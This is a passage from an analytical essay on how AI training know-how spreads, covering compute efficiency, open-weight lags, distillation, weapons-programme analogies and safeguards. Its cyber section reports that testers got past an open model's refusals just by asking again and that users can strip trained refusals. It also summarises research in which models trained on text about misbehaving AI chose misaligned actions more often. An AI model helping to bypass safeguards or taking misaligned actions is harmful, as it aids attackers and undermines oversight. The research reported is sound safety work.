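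The slope was also lower, at 0.47, among the 61 larger models from major developers. At that slope, the extra compute in GPT-4.5 would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5, or roughly 70%.

The estimates of secret sauce are least certain for the companies that people most want to know about. OpenAI's estimated developer effect is equivalent to about ten times the compute, but the 95% range runs from about 0.2 to over 500 times. The study is decent evidence that Microsoft and Nvidia make efficient small models, but almost no evidence about whether OpenAI has secret sauce.

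Even where the developer effect is clear, it includes more than skill. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and "teacher models" as part of it. Their most efficient model at a score of about 15% is Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and training what was left to imitate the original. The compute figure for Minitron covers only about 100 billion tokens of training, so it leaves out nearly all the compute used for the larger model. Microsoft likewise trained its small Phi models on a lot of text written by bigger ones. Training on text that resembles a benchmark would also make a developer look more efficient.

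The 41-fold spread within developers needs similar caution, because some models are specialised for other tasks and many entries on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the main source of data, are fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Still, if part of the spread is real, even a company with good staff can't count on all its models turning out equally well.

A bigger difficulty is that using more compute itself takes know-how. Since 6ND counts only the final run, the regression leaves out ablations and failed attempts like BLOOM's 104-billion-parameter runs. When a company keeps 16,000 chips working for two months, the regression attributes the result to compute, although much of it comes from engineering skill.

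The data also stop in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering. Mertens and colleagues report that when they included ten such models, frontier progress appeared less dependent on scale.

### Who followed GPT-3

Ben Cottier instead used the time lags between models. For Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, he studied GPT-3 and eight similar models, mostly during 2022, and contacted about 17 people with experience building large models. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, but did not disclose it for another year. Meta was the first to succeed in deliberately replicating GPT-3, with OPT-175B in May 2022. EleutherAI had also tried, but its largest model was much smaller.

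DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, text and chips. According to Cottier, they had not realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably performance improves with scale, until OpenAI showed them. For the other followers, the main obstacle was the cost of compute, and the next was finding people with the right experience. Cottier also put rough figures on several pieces of know-how:

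| Know-how | Estimated effect | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's published hyperparameters | Saved EleutherAI 1 month | 0–3 months |
| Missing training code | Cost EleutherAI 2 months | 1–6 months |
| Missing training code | Cost Meta 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| Missing training text and code to process it | Cost EleutherAI 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |

These are small delays compared with the two years that replication took. The same gap delayed Meta much less than it delayed EleutherAI, presumably because Meta had more people who could write the code themselves.

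Money could replace some of the missing expertise. Cottier estimates that only the best three to seven laboratories had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3 on a total compute budget of about $2 million. With about $10 million, a team could afford more failed runs and would need only about four people, with a combined two years' experience of large models.

His cost estimates show how much of the budget goes on trial and error:

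| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final run was about a quarter of the total for each model. Meta could read the settings in the GPT-3 paper, yet by these estimates it still used over 70% of its compute on other runs. Better chips explain much of the fall in cost between the two models.

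All of Cottier's numbers are estimates with wide ranges, and he describes many of his conclusions as partly intuition. The developers of all nine models had published their architectures and hyperparameters, so the cases don't show how long it would take to follow a developer that publishes neither.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1 is closer to that situation. When OpenAI released a preview in September 2024, it explained that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length before answering. It didn't publish the method, and it hid the raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons in a similar way, on 20 January 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimates that R1 was 130 days behind the closed frontier at its release, which is the time that had passed since the release of o1-preview.

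DeepSeek also seems to have needed much less compute than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The o1 figure is a "speculative guesstimate" that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and spent relatively little on the later training.

DeepSeek had already caught up in pretraining and only had to work out the reinforcement learning, so the four months don't measure how long it takes to catch up in pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, accounts for about 80% of R1's compute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, DeepSeek-V3 scored 133, slightly above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 129.

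Knowing that reasoning models worked probably helped followers a lot. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because a breakthrough at one laboratory convinces others to put effort into the same thing. GPT-3 had a similar effect on DeepMind. Followers gain this kind of knowledge as soon as the leader announces a product, however little it publishes about the method.

R1 may have been further behind than its benchmark scores suggested. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, R1 didn't fully catch up with o1-preview on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. But they think later open models such as Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

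### The present lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models are useful for measuring lags because anyone can test them, and most of their developers have less compute than the leaders. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

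Epoch AI's "not significantly better" standard is generous to open models. Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would rise to six months.

Two later estimates are similar or lower. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open models, put the lag at 4.4 months using data up to 1 September. Raschka used a different index and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because no better open model had come out since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

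The estimated lag depends as much on how it is counted as on the benchmark. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, because its score matched that of a closed model released in May. Yet on WeirdML, the same Llama was the first open model to match GPT-4, which had come out sixteen months earlier. The 71-day figure is counted back from Llama's release, so it doesn't show how long anyone who wanted an open model as good as GPT-4 had to wait.

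The benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open models. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. Closed laboratories also hold back some of their best models. Tom's Hardware reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on another broad index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that the lag in cyber abilities is six to seven months.

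Missing know-how can explain only part of any of these lags. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But Epoch AI points out that these two companies still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Evidently they still have to find out for themselves what works, despite job moves, gossip and published code.

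### How fast catching up gets cheaper

A follower with less compute can also wait, because the compute needed to reach a given level keeps falling. If the leader used g times as much compute as the follower can afford, and efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the follower needs

t = ln g / ln r

years to catch up with the leader's old model. Estimates of r differ enormously. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the pretraining compute for a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the estimate comes from its Technical Governance Team.)

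| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to close a tenfold gap in compute |
|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months |
| 16× | 10 months |
| 60× | 7 months |

The MIRI analysis uses Epoch AI's compute estimates. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope implies that the compute needed falls 16-fold per year, and a weighted average implies about 60-fold. The analyst's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

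Critics objected that later models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks or on leaked questions. More of them are also reasoning models, which use extra compute for each answer that the analysis doesn't count. But in a discussion involving Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, the sceptical side agreed that threefold was too low for catching up.

The estimates also measure different things. In Mertens and colleagues' data, average efficiency rose 7.5-fold in a little over a year and a half, or about 3.5-fold a year. Over a similar period, the least compute any major developer used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, or about 14-fold a year. The last model to set that record was Minitron, which was distilled from a teacher model. A follower probably cares more about the record than the average, but it can match the record only if it knows how the record-holder did it and has a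 similar teacher model.

Even the fastest rate in the table doesn't produce a lag as short as four months for a developer with a tenth of the compute. Followers' budgets are growing too, which explains part of the discrepancy. Distillation and benchmarks that overstate followers' capabilities may explain some of the rest.

### Distillation as a way round missing know-how

To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to predict them, using the same loss as in pretraining. In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from the probability that the teacher model assigns to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities contain more information than the text alone, but a company that sells access to a model usually provides only the text.

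The developer doesn't need to know how the teacher learned to reason, because the answers contain worked examples of the reasoning. DeepSeek demonstrated this by distilling R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI gives these scores:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
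| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI notes that only about 4 billion tokens of text can be enough to distil R1. Training the 14-billion-parameter model on that much text would take about 3.4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a five-thousandth of what Alibaba had used to pretrain it. But distillation didn't replace that pretraining. A team that can't train a good base model has to download one, and if it wants its own, it faces all the usual problems with data, hyperparameters and loss spikes. The teacher's answers contain no information about how its developer solved those problems.

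Distillation has other limits. The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost most of it on AIME. Distilled models are often weaker at recalling facts and may do well on a few benchmarks without being as good in general. Reasoning well across many kinds of task usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, so the follower still has to build the software and practice problems for that. Nobody can distil a model that its developer keeps private. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute several-fold but doesn't close it.

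American developers say Chinese rivals have distilled their models without permission. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. In February 2026 Google reported that somebody had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to extract its reasoning. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times what can be enough to distil R1.

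In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up similar accusations and hinted at sanctions and a ban on using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. More than 200 companies signed a letter against restricting open models, and OpenAI and Google joined a day late. @IT also explains that developers complain of terms-of-service violations rather than copyright infringement because copyright law for models is unsettled.

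Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Outsiders can't check most of this, because the American companies hold the records of who sent which prompts and the Chinese companies hold the training text. Even proof that a company had distilled Claude wouldn't show how much worse its model would have been without distillation.

Restricting followers' access to leading models might provide some evidence. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released a few weeks later, was 64 days behind the frontier, compared with 95 for Kimi K3, but Moonshot had probably done most of the training before October. The United States has also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere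 in Asia, so if the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was reduced access to Claude's answers or to Nvidia's chips.

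## What this means for the spread of dangerous abilities and of safeguards

A follower's delay matters most when the technology is dangerous, because governments and defenders can use the time. Researchers who study weapons have argued since the 1990s that missing tacit knowledge causes such delays, and they have decades of history to study.

### Copying the bomb

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that written knowledge isn't enough to build a nuclear weapon. If design work stopped and nobody trained successors, the weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them.

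According to MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, most of the relevant physics was in place when the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943. Its first plan provided for about forty people. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. The laboratory had taken on some extra work, but mostly the practical engineering had turned out far harder than the physicists expected. The Soviet Union and Britain then set out to copy the American design, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it:

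| Country | Start to first test | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | A detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | Over twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955–1960 | None known |
| China | About 1955–1964 | Very little, though the Soviets gave other technical help |

These times don't measure design skill alone, since every country in the table also had to produce its own nuclear material, a huge industrial job. MacKenzie admits this and declines to estimate how long the design work took. The case that comes closest to isolating design skill is Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory that opened in 1952 and could draw on the national stock of material. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that its staff had access to all the written knowledge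 from Los Alamos. Their first two tests still failed. But Livermore had deliberately tried designs unlike those of Los Alamos, so its failures don't show that a novice can't copy an existing design.

Some of the nuclear record goes against the argument. The first test seems to have worked in every known nuclear weapons programme outside the United States. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the Americans had. Knowing that a weapon is possible also helps. Britain's success in 1952 weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build the bomb.

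MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapon designers, who insisted that their computer programs couldn't replace judgement. The designers thought a prediction was pretty good if the actual explosion came within 25% of it. By Dennis's account, training a designer takes about ten years, and even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50. The designers had a reason to stress experience, because it was an argument against a test ban, but the few who favoured a ban stressed tacit knowledge too.

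This evidence fits well with Dennis's conclusion, in a CIA journal, that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but that the lack probably won't stop it.

### Biological weapons

Information and expertise aren't enough to make a nuclear weapon, which also requires rare material. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that they aren't enough for biological weapons either, and that success also depends on how people organise and manage the work. Officials have often assumed that biological weapons are easy to make because much of the equipment and material has civilian uses. Ouagrham-Gormley's later book of the same title draws on long interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists.

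On the podcast Hear This Idea (*Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet facility where leading civilian virologists needed about five years to learn the work, even with training from experienced weapons scientists. American scientists, who had nobody to learn from, told her it took them about two decades. She also describes a researcher from Belgium who spent a year in New York learning to prepare a cell extract. He eventually succeeded there but couldn't do it again at home, and his colleagues suspected that the water was the cause.

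Secrecy makes tacit knowledge harder to pass on, because people pick it up by working side by side and a covert programme separates them so that no one can reveal much. Some of the knowledge also belongs to a team rather than to any one person. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they wouldn't go to other countries. Ouagrham-Gormley supported this at first, but later concluded that in some places it had kept dangerous teams together and helped them maintain their skills.

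When she asked former weapons scientists whether terrorists could make such a weapon, some said at once that it would be easy. After going through the stages one by one, they changed their minds. Experts evidently forget how much they know. Governments consult these same experts, so official estimates may have been too pessimistic.

### How far the comparison holds for pretraining

MacKenzie and Spinardi define explicit knowledge as information that people can store, copy and transfer by impersonal means, such as computer files (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). A trained model fits that definition. Its developers may have needed years of judgement to produce the weights, but anyone with the file has the finished model. By contrast, the Soviet Union still needed four years of work to build a bomb after a spy gave it a drawing of one.

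Software is also easier to copy than laboratory skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands", but now laboratories buy a machine. Megatron-LM similarly made it easier to split a model across chips. Such tools don't replace all the skill needed, though. Iraq bought much of what it wanted for its nuclear programme before 1991 but was still short of skilled people, and BLOOM's trial runs failed despite using Megatron-LM.

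Feedback is quicker in pretraining than in nuclear weapons development, at least on small models. SmolLM3's developers could test a change in a day and a half, whereas nuclear tests were rare, expensive and detectable by other countries. A full-size training run is more like a nuclear test, because a team may get only one attempt in a year and some faults don't appear until months in. Unlike a covert weapons programme, a pretraining team can also ask publicly for help, as Marin did by posting its loss curve.

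The comparison holds reasonably well for a team that trains a model from scratch, though the delays are shorter. It fails for anyone who can get a trained model's weights.

### Three routes to a dangerous ability

| Route | Does missing pretraining know-how get in the way? | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model from scratch | Yes, it causes delay and wasted runs | Chips, money, text |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Hardly | Machines to run it, some skill in fine-tuning |
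| Use a company's service | No | The company's filters, monitoring and bans |

Even for GPT-3-like models, building one, running an existing one and paying for access took different amounts of money and skill, according to Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities. He was 85% confident that everyone publicly known to have built one was a well-funded machine learning company or had such a company as a partner. But he thought hundreds to thousands of people could run one. A very good computer science graduate could set up BLOOM in three months, and running it for a day would produce about 150 million words for $240 in computing. The same amount of text through OpenAI's service cost $4,000 and took almost no skill.

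Cottier concluded from this that anyone who wants to limit the spread of such models should concentrate on the development stage, where the barriers are highest. That works only while the weights stay private, because anyone who has them benefits from the developer's know-how, whether the developer released them or someone stole them.

A would-be weapon maker may still be held back by lacking a second kind of know-how, skill in the dangerous activity itself. A model can provide text, but the Belgian researcher had excellent instructions and a year of personal teaching, and he still failed at home. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, a model's answers help less in biology than they seem to. Cyberattacks are different because they take place entirely on computers, where a model can do the work itself, see at once whether it succeeded and try again if it failed.

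### The gap in cyber abilities

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for the closed model it roughly matched and counted the months between their releases.

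AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and the model had five attempts at each. They ranged from tasks for someone with technical training but little security experience to tasks for a security expert with over ten years' experience. The second was a set of simulated networks, in which the model had to carry out a whole attack alone. The main network has about 20 computers, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

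| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Main simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI's headline figure for the two models' lag is 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. But on the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't the best at hacking even when it came out. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on that test must therefore be more than seven months, so the headline figure describes only GLM-5.2.

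AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. When a model gets stuck, the results don't show whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they don't show how either model would do against a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which probably makes the lag look slightly longer than it is.

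The estimate also can't predict how soon open models will match the jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 came out two months after those models and matched neither. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at attacking software. That fits Barry's later estimate of six to seven months and suggests the narrowing AISI measured may not have lasted.

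The safeguards on the open models had little effect. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing. Even a developer that tries harder has few options, because it can't monitor or ban people who run the model on their own machines, and those users can often remove its trained refusals quite easily.

Price is also a concern. At the developers' listed prices, a full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts help a lot against many easy targets, but not if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

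The lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can run an equally good model without safeguards. Keeping know-how unpublished can't lengthen that time much when a developer is only a few months behind.

### The case for guarding training methods

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants American laboratories to guard their methods far more strictly. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, he distinguishes stealing a model's weights from stealing "algorithmic secrets", the technical advances needed to build the next model. He thought protecting the secrets was more urgent, because laboratories were already developing the techniques behind much more powerful systems, and GPT-4's weights would be of little use to China without the methods.

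He measures the secrets' value by the computing power they save. If better methods cut the compute needed roughly threefold a year (half an order of magnitude), the savings reach tenfold in two years and a hundredfold in four. A country that kept those advances to itself would have an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. He notes that the United States accepts large costs to restrict chip exports, and he thought those restrictions raised China's computing costs perhaps threefold.

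Aschenbrenner believes such secrets can be kept. Perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need the details of any one breakthrough, and the employer could vet them and watch them closely. Trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He wants much stronger measures to guard against the most determined foreign spies, including data centres cut off from outside networks, security clearances and government help. He responds to the objection that this would slow research by arguing that progress at 90% of the speed is better than having a rival steal all of it. He also thinks a lead of a year or two would leave enough time to make very powerful systems safe, but a lead of a month or two would not.

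Physicists argued over secrecy before the atomic bomb was built. Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite might work in a reactor, and German scientists, who had a misleading result of their own, turned to heavy water instead. Fermi's result is a good example of a single withheld fact that would have helped a rival. It is less clear how much the secrecy mattered, because Germany, Dennis notes, had decided by late 1941 not to attempt a full-scale bomb project.

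Cottier holds a milder version of the same view. He proposes that the top developers talk privately about the risks of disclosing important insights, spend more on security and stop releasing large new datasets. Outsiders could still train on a dataset through "structured access", without receiving a copy. He also found that delaying publication is a real alternative to permanent secrecy. By his estimate, OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for nine, and he thinks both delays slowed others significantly. But he guessed that careful private talks had only a 20% chance of withholding one insight a year as important as Chinchilla, with a range of 1% to 50%.

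### The case against

Withholding an idea delays its spread only until someone else thinks of it. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had never published GPT-3 or its scaling laws, another developer would have found one or the other within about six months (his 90% range is 1 to 18 months). Withholding smaller details has less effect. He thinks publishing every hyperparameter saves a follower about 8% of the compute needed to replicate a model.

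Cottier also considers compute both more important than methods and easier to control, since chips are physical objects. The regression by Mertens and colleagues also suggests that compute matters more, although its figures for the best models are uncertain. Aschenbrenner says evidence of this kind made compute seem to explain everything because, until recently, everyone published their methods. He expected the gaps between companies and between countries to grow much wider once they stopped publishing.

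He expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default if they could keep their secrets, but so far open-weight models have stayed a few months behind. The secrets may have leaked, as he feared, or they may never have been worth 10 times the compute. DeepSeek-V3 surprised people inside American companies, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

Secrecy also hampers work inside the laboratory, as it did in the covert programmes Ouagrham-Gormley studied. Aschenbrenner's figure of a 10% slowdown is an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the real effect. Trading firms show that a secretive organisation can still do well, but their employees don't have to keep thousands of chips working together for months.

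Outsiders would also lose the ability to check claims. Independent researchers found the errors in Kaplan's scaling law and in Chinchilla's published formula only because both teams had published so much. If a laboratory claims to have removed dangerous text from its training data, outsiders can't judge the claim without knowing something about the data and the filter. Cottier wants less publication overall but still recommends supporting scrutiny of the leading developers and some safety research done elsewhere.

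The argument for keeping know-how secret is strongest for a recent, important idea that few people know and a rival could use immediately. It is weak for most of what engineers learn in their daily work. If an open project keeps quiet about a data-shuffling bug, other open projects lose weeks to it, while a well-funded rival is hardly slowed because it will find the bug anyway.

### Removing dangerous text before training

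If users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, a developer might do better to leave dangerous material out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, tests this for biology. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filter uses a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents, which a small classifier can then examine more closely, so the step that needs more computation applies to only a fraction of the text. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

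Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of biological threats, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. More importantly, the models still showed substantial resistance to relearning that knowledge after 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text on the subject. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had usually failed after a few dozen steps.

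This is a large improvement, but training on 300 million tokens doesn't take much computation. The attack takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations by the formula C = 6ND, or under nine hours on one H100, which would cost about $26 at $3 an hour. Someone with more money could train for longer. Most attackers would find it harder to collect that much relevant text and judge which of it was right, so the filter helps mainly against people who lack the expertise to do so.

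A filtered model can also still use dangerous information that it finds by searching the web or reads in a document the user supplies. This access removes much of the protection, and O'Brien and colleagues conclude that developers need other defences as well. They tested fairly small models and measured knowledge with test questions, which are only a proxy for real danger. A much larger model might work out some of the missing material from the ordinary biology it had read.

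Filtering training data is better suited to biology than to hacking. A chatbot for the general public loses little if it knows nothing about dangerous pathogens. But the skills for attacking software are close to those for writing and repairing it, and code made up more than half of Microsoft AI's training mixture. A filter strict enough to prevent hacking would probably ruin the model's ability to program.

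Anthropic reported a similar experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut the model's margin over random guessing on harmful questions by about a third, without a significant loss on harmless tasks.

Researchers have begun to test whether training text affects how a model behaves as well as what it knows. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of writing about AI systems. More text about AI systems that misbehave made the models choose bad actions more often in test scenarios, while more text about well-behaved systems reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. Choosing an action in a written scenario is very different from acting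 in real use, so the drop to 9% may overstate the practical benefit.

### Could another team repeat these methods?

*Deep Ignorance* is the easiest to repeat. It used public text and released both filtered and unfiltered models, so another team can compare its results with theirs. One training run of that size takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations, or roughly $47,000 of H100 time, which some university groups could afford. An appendix includes the prompts used to make a language model turn scientific papers into lectures and multiple-choice exams, but they have a placeholder where the examples should go, so a reader would have to find or write examples before reusing them.

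Repeating the experiment is easier than using the method on a different model. A developer with its own crawl would have to choose how strict to make the filter, and the right setting depends on the rest of its pipeline, as the two opposite experiences with removing duplicates show. It would also need to train with and without the filter to see whether general ability suffers, and variation between random seeds could easily hide a small loss.

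Anthropic described its classifier but not the text it filtered, so another company could try the idea but not match the result. *Alignment Pretraining* is closer to *Deep Ignorance*, since it used models of the same size and shared its data.

Developers have to apply all three methods during pretraining or shortly afterwards. A company that learns of them later can't simply add them to a finished model, and a company that builds on someone else's weights depends on what the original developer did. So every team that pretrains models needs this know-how, including the followers from whom Aschenbrenner would like to withhold everything else.

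### Sharing safeguards without sharing the rest

Some protective know-how gives a competitor almost no advantage. Competitors can't learn how to train a better model from a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, or from a report of a new way to get round refusals. A finding that filtering is cheap and does little harm is also safe to publish. MacKenzie found that knowing a nuclear bomb was possible encouraged other countries to try to build one, and knowing that a safeguard is possible should likewise encourage other developers to try it.

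The details of a safeguard can be harder to separate from dangerous know-how. A classifier built to remove dangerous biology from training text could also help someone collect it, so a developer may reasonably publish how well the classifier works but share it only with people it trusts. Other safety methods also improve the model. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly for safety, and it later made chatbots far more useful and easier to sell. Work on cleaner training text can also improve both safety and usefulness, since filters for danger and filters for quality use much the same techniques.

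Companies have found a few ways to share without publishing everything. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about weaknesses, threats and worrying abilities in their models. The agreement covers warnings better than training methods. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems and published the results, which required access to the models but not to the methods used to train them. Government institutes such as AISI can do similar tests for many companies at once.

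Cottier's structured access could extend to training data. An outside team could run its own filter over a company's text, or train a small model on it, and report the results without taking the text away. This would let the team check a claim like Anthropic's without exposing contracts or trade secrets. The company would still have to provide machines and staff time, and it could choose which text to show.

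The Forum's early members were all American companies, several of which keep their best models closed. They did not include DeepSeek, Zhipu AI or Moonshot, whose open-weight models AISI tested or planned to test. Published work matters more for those developers than any private agreement, because they can read *Deep Ignorance*. They may still choose not to use its filter, and a single capable model released without it would give attackers a way around the filters on everyone else's models.
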